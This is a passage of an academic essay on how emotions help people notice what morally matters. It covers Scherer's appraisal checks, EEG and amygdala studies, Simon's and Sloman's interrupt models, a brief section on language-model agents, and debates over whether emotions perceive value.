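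These corrections have limits. De Sousa told Dąbrowski that art, literature and reflection can modify early scenarios "to some extent", but that most people's emotional lives keep repeating the same patterns. Readers also find it hard to imagine themselves endorsing judgements that conflict with their own values, a difficulty that philosophers have noticed since Hume and now call imaginative resistance. A novel may therefore fail to change the responses that most need changing.

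### Prejudice and extreme cases

If children learn normal responses from the people around them, they will also learn those people's prejudices. De Sousa accepts this, and told Price that the emotions people have, and even the ones they ascribe to themselves, depend partly on ideology, by which he means a tendency to mistake arbitrary norms for consequences of natural facts. For instance, someone who grows up believing that people are naturally monogamous may take her jealousy as proof that her partner has wronged her.

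De Sousa gives a much worse example in *Moral Emotions*. In a television interview, he saw several men who had killed a sister or daughter because someone had raped her. They showed no guilt or ambivalence, since they believed she had brought dishonour on the family. Most people would think it decisive that the woman had no choice in what happened to her, but the men had learned a scenario in which that fact didn't matter. De Sousa replies that custom never justifies an emotion, and that people appeal to tradition because they have no better reason. That is too sweeping, because people can follow a good custom without being able to defend it. But he is right that the custom alone doesn't show that the emotion fits.

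Holism has difficulty with this case because the men's emotions may have agreed with one another and with those of everyone they respected. De Sousa himself says that coherence among emotions guarantees only that they could all be correct together. The emotions of a closed society can therefore meet all of its own standards and still be wrong. To notice this, the men would have needed a point of view that their upbringing had left out, such as the woman's.

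A pattern can also mislead when nobody has taught anything false. Riquelme and Munita describe children who grow up with domestic violence and become skilled at reading and showing emotion in that setting. Such a child may learn that a raised voice means somebody is about to be hit. At home this is accurate and may prevent an injury. In a playground, where teachers shout to be heard, it causes frequent false alarms, and a child watching for a blow may miss an invitation to play. More reflection may not help much, because the child has good evidence for the pattern. Long experience of raised voices that lead to nothing would help.

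Learning from extreme cases can also leave a person too little alarmed by milder ones. Villains in children's stories tend to do obviously terrible things. Nell learned about betrayal from a promise broken within a day and a boy who gave up his family for sweets. She may be slow to notice betrayal in a friend who has stopped defending her when other people laugh.

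## How the mind detects that something matters

Before Nell can see her colleague's silence as a betrayal, she has to register that the silence might matter. Psychologists call this step relevance detection and treat it as the start of appraisal, in which a person evaluates how an event bears on her concerns. Appraisal theorists hold that this evaluation determines which emotion she feels, if any, which would explain why the same event affects people differently. In *The Emotion Process*, Scherer and Moors (2019) report how more than 3,000 working adults expected to feel if they overheard two friends saying unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43 per cent chose anger, 38 per cent sadness and 14 per cent good humour, and many chose more than one emotion.

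### Scherer's sequence of checks

The psychologist Klaus Scherer has been developing an especially detailed appraisal theory, the component process model, since 1984. He holds that people evaluate an event through a series of checks in a fixed order. Coutinho, Gentsch and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography*, describe four stages, in which people check the event's relevance, its implications, their ability to cope with it and its fit with norms. Each check builds on earlier ones, and the series repeats as the situation develops.

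Suppose Leo is drawing up the schedule for the office move and reaches the line about Ana. The relevance stage has three checks. The first is for novelty, and it detects anything new or unexpected, such as a walking stick in a message about parking. The second is for intrinsic pleasantness, which is whether something is agreeable regardless of what Leo wants. The thought of someone limping along with a box is mildly disagreeable. The third is for whether the event bears on his goals. Ana's boxes don't matter to Leo if he wants only to finish the schedule, but they do if he also wants his colleagues to get through the move unhurt.

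Leo then assesses the implications by considering who or what caused the situation, what is likely to happen, whether he expected it, whether it helps or hinders his goals, and how urgent it is. Perhaps nobody thought to offer Ana help, she could easily fall on the stairs, and the move is on Friday. To judge whether he can cope, he considers whether anyone can control the situation, whether he can change it himself, and how well he could adjust if he can't. Nobody can heal Ana's leg by Friday, but Leo can put someone on the schedule to carry her boxes. Finally, he compares the situation and his own conduct with his standards and other people's. If he decides that he should have asked about this weeks ago, his worry may turn into guilt.

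Scherer gives several reasons for this order. One is that people have limited capacity, so they would waste effort working out how to cope with something that doesn't matter. Another is evolutionary. As *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective* explains, he expects the checks most basic to survival to come first, and thinks very simple animals may have crude versions of them. Comparing an event with norms takes more complex thought, and according to the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, only humans do this.

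Even if people consult norms last, a morally relevant feature can stand out at once, before anyone recognises it as a moral matter. Ana's struggle can draw Leo's attention because it is unpleasant and bears on something he cares about, before he has compared anything with a norm. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2018), in *An Appraisal-Driven Componential Approach to the Emotional Brain*, define relevance in terms of a person's concerns, which include values as well as needs, goals and desires.

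The order matters more when a wrong is pleasant for the person who has to notice it. Suppose another message gives Leo the window desk that his manager had promised to somebody else. The news is pleasant and serves his goals, so unless fairness is already one of his concerns, only the comparison with norms would reveal a problem. He may have moved on to the next message before he makes that comparison. If Scherer is right, people should generally be quicker to notice suffering than an unfair arrangement that benefits them.

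Scherer's list of checks does not explain how Leo tells that a remark bears on his goals. If he had to compare every phrase with every goal, he would face the frame problem again. More plausibly, his concerns make him sensitive to certain things in advance, much as hunger makes people notice the smell of bread.

### Testing the order

Researchers have tested the order of these checks mainly with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp millisecond by millisecond. They vary one property of an event, such as how familiar a picture is, and look for when the recordings begin to differ. In Grandjean and Scherer (2008), *Unpacking the Cognitive Architecture of Emotion Processes*, novelty began to affect the recordings within about 130 milliseconds of a picture's appearance, and pleasantness between 100 and 130. Whether the picture mattered to the task had an effect from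 about 130 milliseconds, and whether it helped the person's goals from about 250. Grandjean and Scherer concluded that the checks run in sequence and that the early ones are automatic, while judging the effect on goals takes more effort.

Van Peer, Grandjean and Scherer (2014), in *Sequential unfolding of appraisals*, again found that novelty had an effect before pleasantness did. The main effects came at about 200 to 300 milliseconds for novelty and 300 to 400 for pleasantness, considerably later than in 2008, so the order looks more dependable than any particular timing. The two effects also interacted between 650 and 800 milliseconds, which suggests that how people process pleasantness depends on whether they have found the picture novel.

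Later checks are harder to study with pictures, so researchers used gambling tasks. In *Temporal dynamics of event-related potentials related to goal conduciveness and power appraisals* (2013), players saw feedback showing whether they had won or lost and whether they could change the outcome. Winning or losing affected the EEG at about 230 to 300 milliseconds, and power over the outcome at about 350 to 600, as Scherer had predicted.

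Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015), in *Temporal dynamics and potential neural sources of goal conduciveness, control, and power*, repeated the experiment with 24 students and also varied how often players had a choice. This time both the outcome and the player's power affected the earlier signal. Gentsch and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the fixed order, and suggest that the early signal may register anything that gets in the way of a goal, and that the brain separates the different kinds of information afterwards. That is possible, but they proposed it to explain a result they had not predicted.

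Facial muscles respond later than the brain activity measured by EEG, but in a similar order. In Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015), *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task*, wins and losses affected the muscles from about 600 milliseconds, and power affected them from about 800 milliseconds. The results for control were inconclusive. Sander and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the novelty of a stimulus affected heart rate sooner than its pleasantness did.

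In a more demanding test, Coutinho and colleagues trained a computer program on recordings from some participants to see whether it could identify the results of checks in others. From averaged EEG recordings, it distinguished novel pictures from familiar ones with about 84 per cent accuracy and high power from low with about 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could not consistently detect the other three checks, and it detected none of the five from the facial recordings. Noise in the recordings may explain these failures, but they make it harder to believe that every check has a clear effect on the face.

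EEG also cannot show when a person finishes a check, only when two conditions start to differ. Two processes that begin together could look sequential if one takes longer to produce a measurable difference. *Spatiotemporal pattern of appraising social and emotional relevance* still treats the order in which the brain processes different features as an open question. None of these experiments varied whether an event complied with a norm, so Scherer's claim that norms are checked last rests on his theoretical reasons.

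### The amygdala

Many neuroscientists have linked relevance detection to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, best known for its role in fear. In 2003, David Sander, Jordan Grafman and Tiziana Zalla proposed that it detects anything relevant to a person, not only threats. This would explain why pleasant things can also activate it.

Recordings from inside the amygdala support the broader view. *Temporal dynamics of amygdala response to emotion- and action-relevance* reports responses to fearful faces, and also to plain squares and circles when these were the targets in a task. A square isn't threatening, so its relevance to the task must explain the response. Emotional relevance generally affected the amygdala's response earlier than task relevance did.

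These recordings show that the amygdala responds to relevant things, but not that people need it to detect them. Researchers have studied that question by testing patients with brain damage for a lapse in attention called the attentional blink. When people look for two target words in a rapid stream, they often miss the second if it follows soon after the first, but they are less likely to miss it if it is emotionally arousing. In 2001 Adam Anderson and Elizabeth Phelps reported that SP, a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides, did not have this advantage for emotional words. All the healthy people they tested did better than she did. This suggested that people need the amygdala to prioritize relevant things automatically.

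In *Automatic relevance detection in the absence of a functional amygdala*, Bach, Talmi and colleagues (2011) gave a similar task to 34-year-old identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of each twin's brain. A new word appeared every tenth of a second, and the twins had to report the two white words among the black ones. The second white word came one to three places after the first and was either neutral or unpleasant. The twins recalled more of the unpleasant words than the neutral ones, and the difference was close to the average for healthy people. Bach and colleagues estimated that 40 to 53 per cent of healthy people would show a smaller difference.

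The difference between SP and the twins may come from when the damage occurred. The disease damages the amygdala gradually during childhood and adolescence, so other parts of the twins' brains may have had time to take over. SP had surgery on her right temporal lobe at 48, although doctors do not know when the damage on her left side began. Bach and colleagues think SP's problem more likely came from damage outside the amygdala, since her surgery also affected areas involved in vision. But Anderson and Phelps had found no impairment in patients with damage only to the right temporal lobe, and SP had no visible damage on the left beyond the amygdala. The timing explanation therefore seems at least as good.

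Early damage to the amygdala may still have some effect. Pishnamazi, Tafakhori and colleagues (2016), in *Attentional bias towards and away from fearful faces is modulated by developmental amygdala damage*, found that such damage changes how fearful faces attract and repel attention. The amygdala probably contributes to relevance detection in most people, but the twins show that a brain can prioritize emotional words without it.

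### How strongly emotional things draw attention

Emotional things usually draw only slightly more attention than neutral ones. In 2016 Eva Pool and colleagues combined 243 studies with about 9,000 healthy participants and found that pleasant images drew more attention than neutral ones by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when the images related to a participant's particular concerns, such as food for someone hungry, which suggests that people detect relevance and not just pleasantness.

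Whether threats draw extra attention depends heavily on how anxious a person is. In 2007 Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues combined 172 studies and found that anxious people pay more attention to threats than to neutral things, by a little under half a standard deviation. They found no such bias in people who were not anxious. A mildly threatening word or face may not matter much to someone who isn't anxious.

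Strong images can have larger effects, and they draw attention away from other things. *The emotional attentional blink* (McHugo, Olatunji and Zald, 2013) reviews an effect of the same name, in which an arousing picture unrelated to the task makes people miss targets for several hundred milliseconds afterwards. Reading email is much slower than this, but a furious complaint about the coffee machine could have a similar effect on how someone reads the next message, the one about Ana.

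### Whether moral content draws attention

These experiments used emotional words and pictures, which need not have anything to do with morality. Gantman and Van Bavel (*The moral pop-out effect*, 2014) tested moral content by showing people strings of letters very briefly and asking whether each was a word. Participants recognised moral words such as "kill" and "should" more often than non-moral ones such as "die" and "could". The two sets of words were equally long and equally common. Gantman and Van Bavel took this as evidence that people more readily become aware of what is morally relevant.

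Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas*, argued that the effect comes from memory and is not specific to morality. Reading a word briefly makes related words easier to recognise, which psychologists call semantic priming. The moral words in the original experiments were related to one another, but the non-moral words were miscellaneous. Firestone and Scholl found the same kind of advantage for words about fashion, such as "pajamas", and transport.

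One defence of the original interpretation is that similar results can have different causes. Words such as "pilot" and "airport" prime each other because their meanings are related. Moral words are more varied, since "kill" refers to a violent act and "just" to an abstract quality, and people may not store them in memory as one category. In 2016 Gantman and Van Bavel also reported that the advantage shrank after people had seen justice done. Priming alone would not obviously predict this, but a concern for justice might, if seeing justice done satisfies it as eating satisfies hunger.

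Neither side has shown that a single moral word stands out among unrelated ones, which would be closer to everyday life. If priming explains the effect, it would work against Ana. After dozens of messages about lifts, desks and keys, Leo would be quicker to recognise another mention of a lift, but not a remark about a colleague's difficulty.

EEG studies suggest that people register moral content early. In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when people read short texts, moral violations produced a characteristic brain response earlier than words that made no sense in context did. In *Automatic detection of moral information*, immoral items that appeared unexpectedly in a series produced a response between about 100 and 250 milliseconds, whether or not they were relevant to the participants' task. Moral items produced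 one only later, at about 300 to 400 milliseconds.

The brain may respond early to an immoral item because it is unpleasant, and compare it with norms only afterwards. That would resolve the apparent contradiction with Scherer, who puts norms last. The lack of an early response to good conduct fits this interpretation but does not prove it. To separate the effect of unpleasantness from that of wrongness, researchers would need wrongs that are pleasant to look at, like Leo's window desk.

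People's moral concerns also affect this early stage. In *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, moral words produced a stronger early response than neutral words only in participants who gave more weight than others to harm and care. These participants did not differ from the rest in their response to disgusting words, so they were not simply more sensitive to everything unpleasant.

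### Does relevance detection come before emotion?

Whether relevance detection is part of an emotion or a step before it depends partly on how one defines emotion. Sander and colleagues count it as part of the emotion, by analogy with memory. People have to encode an event before they can remember it, yet psychologists treat encoding as part of memory. A theorist who uses "emotion" only for the response would treat relevance detection as a step before it.

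Scherer and Moors place feeling late in the emotional process, after appraisal has begun to produce bodily changes and impulses to act, which the brain then combines. Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008), in *Conscious emotional experience emerges as a function of multilevel, appraisal-driven response synchronization*, propose that people become conscious of an emotional reaction when lower levels of processing can't deal with the event. On these accounts, Leo needs concerns to register that Ana matters, but he doesn't need to feel anything yet.

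The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. The EEG experiments timed responses to events but not the start of any feeling, and Scherer and Moors note that almost nobody has tried to measure feelings before people put them into words. The attention experiments varied what people saw, not what they felt. Scherer and Moors also expect influence to run in both directions. Once Leo feels uneasy about Ana, he may read the remaining messages differently and notice a remark about the stairs that he would otherwise have skipped.

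This affects the epistemic reading, on which nobody can reliably find what matters without emotion. If relevance detection counts as part of emotion, that claim is true almost by definition. If "emotion" means something felt, the claim is much less secure, because people seem able to register that something matters before they feel anything about it. They may still have needed feelings earlier, to acquire the concerns that make such detection possible.

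A system without feeling might therefore detect relevance if it had something that worked as a concern. The psychologist Nico Frijda, whose account Sander and colleagues draw on, understood a concern as a disposition to want a certain kind of situation to occur or not. Whether anything can want without feeling is disputable, but a stable tendency to bring about some outcomes and prevent others may be enough to work as a concern. Speed and accuracy would not make up for lacking the right concern. If Leo did not care whether his colleagues got hurt, he could understand every word about Ana and still find it irrelevant to his schedule.

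## Emotions as interrupts and alarms in early computer models of the mind

Even if Leo registers that the remark about Ana matters, he will not act on it unless he stops what he is doing. Early computer models of thinking could not stop in this way. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that human thinking begins in close association with feelings and almost always serves several motives at once, while the programs meant to imitate it had no emotions and usually one goal. Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of those programs, agreed that this was a real difference and tried to remove it. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) proposed that much of what people call emotion is a mechanism that lets an urgent need interrupt the current task.

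### Simon's interrupt

Simon assumed that the mind is basically a serial processor, which can deal with only a few items in any tenth of a second. It works down through a hierarchy of goals, in which every step serves the goal at the top. To reach the 1400 block of a street, for example, a person repeatedly walks a block and crosses an intersection until she arrives, and walking each block consists of steps with the left foot and the right.

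Such a system can still have several goals, and it doesn't need emotion to manage them. It can put them in a queue, or add conditions to a single goal, as when a gentleman wants his dinner cooked, legally obtained and eaten with a knife and fork. It can settle for a result that is good enough, or give up when it runs out of time.

A queue fails when something cannot wait. If Leo's brain put "get out from under the falling shelf" behind "finish the schedule", he would not live to finish either. Simon concluded that a creature in an unpredictable world also needs an interrupt system, which works roughly as follows:

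1. Keep a simple monitoring process running alongside the main task.
2. When the monitor detects a possible need, compare its urgency with a threshold.
3. If the urgency is below the threshold, carry on.
4. If it reaches the threshold, suspend the main task and switch to the need.
5. Afterwards, resume the old task or abandon it.

A single processor can switch between monitoring and its other work fast enough to do both, so the monitor doesn't have to be a separate processor. Interruptions may come from events such as a loud noise, from bodily needs such as hunger, which grows more urgent over time, or from memory, as when a worry comes to mind.

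Feeling plays little part in this account. Simon treated bodily arousal as an effect of the interruption, and assumed that the arousal in turn causes feelings. He pointed out that animals still display emotion normally after substantial damage to the connections between the brain and the nerves that produce arousal. He also admitted that his theory probably leaves out some emotions, such as the intense pleasure of listening to music, which need not interrupt anything.

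What interrupts a person changes with experience. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, and may overcorrect a wobble and cause another. With practice she can talk and balance at the same time, and she becomes calmer as interruptions grow rarer. People also learn new cues, especially from one another, because other people are the most active part of their surroundings and matter most to them.

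These two kinds of learning could have opposite effects in the office. Leo may have learned that a colleague's wince is a reason to stop. But if he has organised ten office moves, he may also have a routine that runs with few interruptions. If that routine includes asking who needs help, he can help Ana without being interrupted, but otherwise he may be more likely than a nervous beginner to miss her.

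### Insistence and the filter

The philosopher Aaron Sloman took up Simon's problem but explained emotion differently. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, described emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact, for instance when the imagined violation of one motive disturbs the pursuit of another. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, restate the title's prediction that future robots will have human-like emotional states even if nobody builds emotions into them, because the mechanisms that an independent agent needs will produce such states as a by-product. Simon treats emotion as the useful interrupt itself, whereas Sloman and Croucher treat it as something that happens in any mind with these mechanisms, whether or not it is useful on a given occasion.

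Luc Beaudoin and Sloman later described the machinery in more detail in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991). Each new motive has a degree of "insistence", a quick and rough estimate of how important and urgent it is. A filter blocks motives that are not insistent enough, and its threshold rises while the agent is busy with something important and urgent. The agent considers how important a motive really is, what the agent would have to give up to pursue it, and how long it can wait only after the motive gets through the filter, and may then decide not to act on it.

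Insistence has to be rough because the filter protects slow, careful thought from distraction, so it can't use careful thought to decide what to let in. Beaudoin and Sloman accepted that a quick filter would make mistakes. Beaudoin and colleagues add that nobody could design a perfect one. In their example, a hungry agent comes across a rare source of food while under attack, and may not notice its motive to approach the food because the attack has raised the filter's threshold.

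Suppose a program with such a filter does Leo's job. To use invented numbers, it gives each message 3 points for a sign of physical difficulty, 2 for naming a colleague and 1 for concerning something due this week. The message about Ana scores 6. The threshold is 2 plus the number of tasks in hand. On Monday the program has two tasks, so the threshold is 4, and the program stops to consider whether Ana needs a helper. On Thursday it has five tasks, so the threshold is 7. The same message now fails, and the schedule goes out without her. Similarly, in one experiment, seminary students who were in a hurry often walked past a man slumped in a doorway.

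Suppose the program also gives 5 points for capital letters and 4 for the word "urgent". A furious message about the coffee machine then scores 9 and gets through on both days. Raising the threshold to 10 would stop this false alarm, but it would also block every message about Ana. Lowering the threshold to 6 on Thursday would admit the message about Ana along with every other message that scores 6, and the program would have to take time from its five tasks to consider them.

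One remedy is to let urgency grow as a deadline approaches. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long give each goal an intensity that rises in a straight line and peaks at the last moment when the agent could start and still finish in time. If the move is on Friday morning and finding a helper takes a day, the peak comes on Thursday morning. If the intensity is 3 on Monday morning and peaks at 6, it reaches 4 on Tuesday morning, which is enough to pass a threshold of 4, but it never passes a threshold of 7. An unexpected danger can temporarily raise the intensity, so the sight of Ana on the stairs with a box might succeed even though the message failed.

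The height of an alarm's peak depends on how much the goal matters. Norman and Long imagine Dudley, the hero of a melodrama, who is hungry at lunchtime while Nell lies tied to a railway track. Both alarms are near their peaks, but the one for Nell has the higher peak. If the agent is busy enough, it can fail to respond even to an alarm at its peak.

### What the programs did

Beaudoin and Sloman illustrated their design with a program called the nursemaid, which looks after robot babies in a nursery. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery power or start hitting one another in crowded areas. Simple robot nannies report these problems, and a fixed rule sets the intensity of each report, so a report about a baby near a ditch becomes more intense as the baby gets closer to it. In one scenario, the nursemaid is working out what to do about a baby with a low battery when it infers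 that an older baby is missing. It breaks off, asks every nanny what is in view, and then returns to the battery problem. Meanwhile, it ignores another baby whose battery is also low.

This scenario describes what the program was meant to do. Beaudoin was still implementing it. Other researchers had working programs, but they did simpler things or ran in small artificial worlds. Simon mentions EPAM, a model of rote learning that could interrupt its study of one syllable when the next appeared. Norman and Long tested their alarms on a simulated warehouse agent that took orders from customers.

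In *MINDER1*, Wright and Sloman (1997) built an agent that implemented part of Sloman's architecture in a simulated world. They showed that a state they called perturbance could emerge from interactions among its parts. In this state, insistent motives tend to disrupt an agent's thinking even if it tries to keep them out. Beaudoin and colleagues see the same state in human worry and grief. A bereaved person trying to read the forty messages may find her thoughts returning to the person who died, although there is nothing urgent for her to do. Simon had anticipated part of this when he wrote that a persistent stimulus can keep interrupting even the response to it, preventing any organised response.

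MINDER1 makes it more credible that an interrupt system could produce something like worry without a separate worry module, but it doesn't establish that human worry arises this way. Such a program is valuable for its internal organisation, which is why Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, contrasts definitions of emotion based on things like facial expressions with deeper theories about mechanisms that are hard to observe. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, argue that even designs on paper can clarify old concepts of emotion and generate new ones.

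### Signals without content

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, proposed that emotions interrupt the mind and then keep it in its new state for a while. An interrupt alone would not explain why a person stays frightened after she stops what she was doing. They pictured the mind as many partly independent processors that exchange two kinds of signal. Propositional signals have a structure and represent something, such as "the lift is free at nine". Emotion signals, which represent nothing, spread through the whole system like hormones and put it into one of a few modes. For example, if someone watching television alone hears a door open, the fright interrupts her and leaves her wary for some time.

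These signals occur at turning points in plans, when a person's conscious or unconscious estimate of a plan's chances changes. Oatley and Johnson-Laird tentatively listed five basic emotions:

| Emotion | Turning point | What the person is then inclined to do |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Steps towards the goal are succeeding | Continue, with adjustments |
| Sadness | A major plan fails or a goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
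| Anxiety | Something threatens her safety | Stop, watch carefully or escape |
| Anger | Something frustrates a plan | Try harder, or attack |
| Disgust | Something is offensive to taste | Reject it, or withdraw |

A signal without content can act quickly because no higher process has to interpret it first. It also leaves more choice than a reflex, since it brings forward a small group of goals and possible actions instead of triggering a fixed movement. But the signal alone does not show what caused it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird observe that people can feel bad without knowing why, and that a speaker may lean forward and talk loudly but not feel angry until somebody asks what is wrong. In adults, a full emotion usually includes a conscious evaluation as well, which draws on propositional signals.

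This limits how much an emotion signal can explain about moral salience. The signal might make Leo more watchful as he reads, but without further information he could just as well start worrying about the fire exits. The signal doesn't represent Ana, so something else that does must direct his attention to her.

The turning points also concern a person's own plans. Oatley and Johnson-Laird extend the theory to other people through mutual plans, such as those that promises create. This fits Nell's anger when Ruth gives away her secret, because the two girls had an agreement. Leo has no agreement with Ana about her boxes, so her difficulty is a turning point for him only if her welfare is already one of his goals. Emotions can also spread between people through facial expressions, but a written message about parking does not show Ana's face.

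### Where the triggers come from

These theories give some support to the idea that a system without feeling can notice what matters. Each step of Simon's procedure can run without feeling, and ordinary computers use interrupts all the time, as when a laptop suspends one process to handle a key press. Some theorists keep affect in the mechanism, but even then it can be very simple. In Ortony, Norman and Revelle's account, the lowest level of the mind interrupts and alerts the higher levels, and has only a "proto-affect" confined to the here and now.

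According to *Analysis of a model of emotions*, many theorists hold that a machine with needs, limited power and limited knowledge would have to be emotional to survive in a dangerous world. The argument is fairly convincing if being emotional means having something like an interrupt. But the models give no reason to think the machine would also have to feel anything, so they fit the epistemic reading only if functional emotions count as emotions.

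However, most of what determines salience is built into these models from the start. Beaudoin and Sloman specified in advance what the nannies would report. The list includes an injured baby but not a lonely one, so a lonely baby could never interrupt the nursemaid, however low the threshold. Norman and Long used "demons", small routines that watch for particular conditions, such as a message from a customer. In the example with Ana, whoever chose to give 3 points for physical difficulty had already decided that a struggling colleague matters.

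Simple triggers also miss facts that matter mainly in combination, like Ana's stick and her boxes. Writing a rule for every combination would bring back the frame problem. Simon attributed the triggers to heredity and learning, but he did not explain how a person learns the right ones. Beaudoin and Sloman suggested that a more sophisticated nursemaid could learn its rules for assessing goals. Decades after Simon's work, *Perturbance*, by Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka, still listed how a mind manages insistence among the problems for research.

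### Interrupts in language-model agents

Language models learn much of this from text, so nobody has to write a rule about sticks and boxes. In an agent built on a language model, the model repeatedly reads the text so far, chooses an action such as opening a file, and reads the result. Each new word can depend on all the earlier text, so the remark about Ana can influence the schedule at any point without a separate monitor.

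The resemblance to Simon's design is only partial. If a colleague writes to say that Ana has fallen on the stairs, the model cannot respond until the software running it adds the message to the text. The software's designers decide whether it stops the model at once or waits for the current step to finish. Once the message has been added, a standard model has no separate process that compares its urgency with a threshold and takes over. If the model stops writing the schedule to ask about Ana, the process that was writing the schedule has switched tasks. This may be enough, since Simon allowed one processor to do both jobs.

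Developers can also add a module that scores events against a list of goals and reports the result to the model as "concern" or "alarm". This would make the interrupt explicit, but if developers write the list by hand, the module will have the same blind spots as the nursemaid. The representations of emotion concepts that Sofroniew and colleagues found inside Claude are closer to Oatley and Johnson-Laird's signals because they formed in training and influence what the model does, although influencing an answer is less than suspending a task.

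To test this directly, researchers could give an agent the forty messages along with varying amounts of other work, and record whether it stops to deal with Ana and then returns to the schedule. If it stopped less often as its workload grew, it would be behaving as though it had a filter. If it finished the schedule and mentioned Ana only in a note at the end, it would have registered the remark without being interrupted by it.

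## Whether emotions perceive value or only direct attention

An interrupt can make Leo stop at the remark about Ana, but he may stop without seeing anything bad in it. Philosophers disagree about whether emotion supplies that perception. Some hold that Leo's concern makes him aware that Ana's situation is bad, much as his eyesight makes him aware that a box is square. Others hold that concern only keeps his mind on Ana, and that he has to work out what is wrong by other means.

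### Emotions as perceptions of value

The view that emotions perceive value is called the perceptual theory. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, defends it against the idea that emotions are or involve judgements. Kurth, Crosby and Basse, in *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, explain that she means it literally, so that someone disgusted by maggot-infested meat perceives the meat as disgusting. Sabine Döring instead draws an analogy between emotion and perception. A woman who feels indignant when a carer harshly punishes a toddler has the impression that the punishment is unjust, just as someone who sees a cat on a mat has the impression that the cat is there. Robert Roberts describes emotions as ways of construing a situation in light of something one cares about.

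The perceptual theory explains how a woman can fear her neighbour's dog Fido and believe he is harmless without contradicting herself. Fido seems dangerous to her despite her belief, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion seem unequal even to someone who knows they are equal.

It also gives emotions a role in justifying beliefs. Someone who hears a B flat has a reason to believe somebody played one, unless she knows her hearing is damaged. In the same way, Leo's pity would give him a reason to believe Ana's situation is bad, even if he could offer no further argument. The reason would lose its force if he learned that he was only feeling low from lack of sleep. Tappolet suggests that a true moral belief based on an emotion counts as knowledge if nothing undermines it in this way. This appeals to philosophers who think moral arguments must start from premises that aren't themselves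 argued for but doubt people have a special faculty of moral intuition.

In *What "Values" Are Emotions About?*, Milona argues that emotions make things stand out by representing them as reasons to act. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to take a family holiday next month. Her fear of her boss's reaction makes his likely annoyance stand out as a reason to stay at work, while her enthusiasm makes the time with her family stand out as a reason to go. Milona rejects the alternative that her fear represents only that fear is fitting, because she is wondering what to do, not what to feel. On that view, she would also need a further principle for weighing fitting fear against fitting enthusiasm, whereas she can weigh reasons for action directly.

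If Milona is right, Leo notices Ana's boxes and sees them as a reason to change the schedule in a single step. Not all salience can work this way, since a yellow banana in a black-and-white picture stands out without seeming good or bad. But Milona's view explains why a morally salient remark seems to matter, while a message in capital letters may just be hard to ignore.

One objection to the view that emotions perceive value is that people recognise many wrongs without feeling anything about them. András Szigeti points out that someone who contributes to pollution along with thousands of others tends to feel no guilt, though the harm may be serious. Milona (2016), in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, replies that people can't see protons but know about them through things they can see. Similarly, they may learn from emotion that suffering is bad for people, and then infer that pollution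 is wrong. Moral knowledge would then still depend on emotion, but someone could recognise a particular wrong without feeling anything about it.

### Brady's alternative

In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Michael Brady argues that emotions help people find reasons but do not supply them. He describes emotion as having two stages. The first is a quick, crude evaluation that produces many false alarms. In the second, the emotion holds the person's attention while she looks for evidence that the evaluation was right. A man who is afraid of a lion, for example, notices its claws and teeth.

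The lion's claws and teeth justify his belief that it is dangerous. Brady argues that once he has noticed them, his fear adds no further justification. At most, it stood in for reasons he had yet to find. Perception seems different, because a woman who says that the cat is on the mat can answer a challenge by saying that she saw it. If a colleague asks Leo why Ana needs a helper, "I feel sorry for her" is a poor answer, and he would do better to mention the stick and the stairs. Brady thinks the search for such reasons also helps people understand why a thing is good or bad, which is more valuable than having a correct belief.

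Milona answers that perception can be crude too. A hiker sees what looks like a distant stream, then comes closer and finds sunlight on a bed of rocks. She corrects one look with another, and nobody concludes that she needs a source of knowledge other than her senses. Emotions also tend to improve with information. A person frightened by a rustle in the bushes usually calms down when she learns that it was the wind.

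He also denies that emotions by their nature lead people to question them. Angry people tend to retaliate, and animals feel fear without considering whether it is accurate. John Monteleone raises a similar doubt in his review of *Emotional Insight*. A dangerous driver who gets angry when somebody honks at him may pay close attention to the situation, but only to find a way to blame the other driver. Attention sustained by emotion can produce excuses as easily as reasons, so a person may also need to care about the truth.

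These replies are convincing about how people behave when emotional, but they do not answer the argument about the lion. Milona's best response comes from his discussion of a harmless snake. A woman who identifies the snake by its markings can conclude without further emotion that it is no threat. But she must already know what would count as a threat, and he thinks she learned this partly from emotions, such as those that accompany pain. So Brady could be right that Leo's pity gives him no reason beyond the stick and the stairs, while Milona is right that Leo would never have counted them as reasons if he had never felt anything.

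### Whether trained attention is enough

Vance and Werner try to explain moral perception without claiming that anyone perceives value. They distinguish contentful moral perception, in which a person can see an act as cruel much as a forester sees a tree as a Scots pine, from attentional moral perception. In the attentional theory, her attention goes to the features that make the act cruel, such as the victim's wince, and this affects what she then judges and does. She need not see the cruelty itself.

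Vance and Werner recommend the attentional theory because it requires fewer assumptions. Critics of the contentful theory doubt that cruelty has a distinctive look, and some argue that moral properties cannot affect the senses because they don't cause anything. The attentional theory avoids both problems because it only requires emotions to direct attention to ordinary features, such as a wince. Vance and Werner think this attention is also enough to explain what makes a virtuous person perceptive. She notices things that others overlook, recognises that a situation is a moral one before applying any theory, and makes fewer mistakes about whether someone is suffering.

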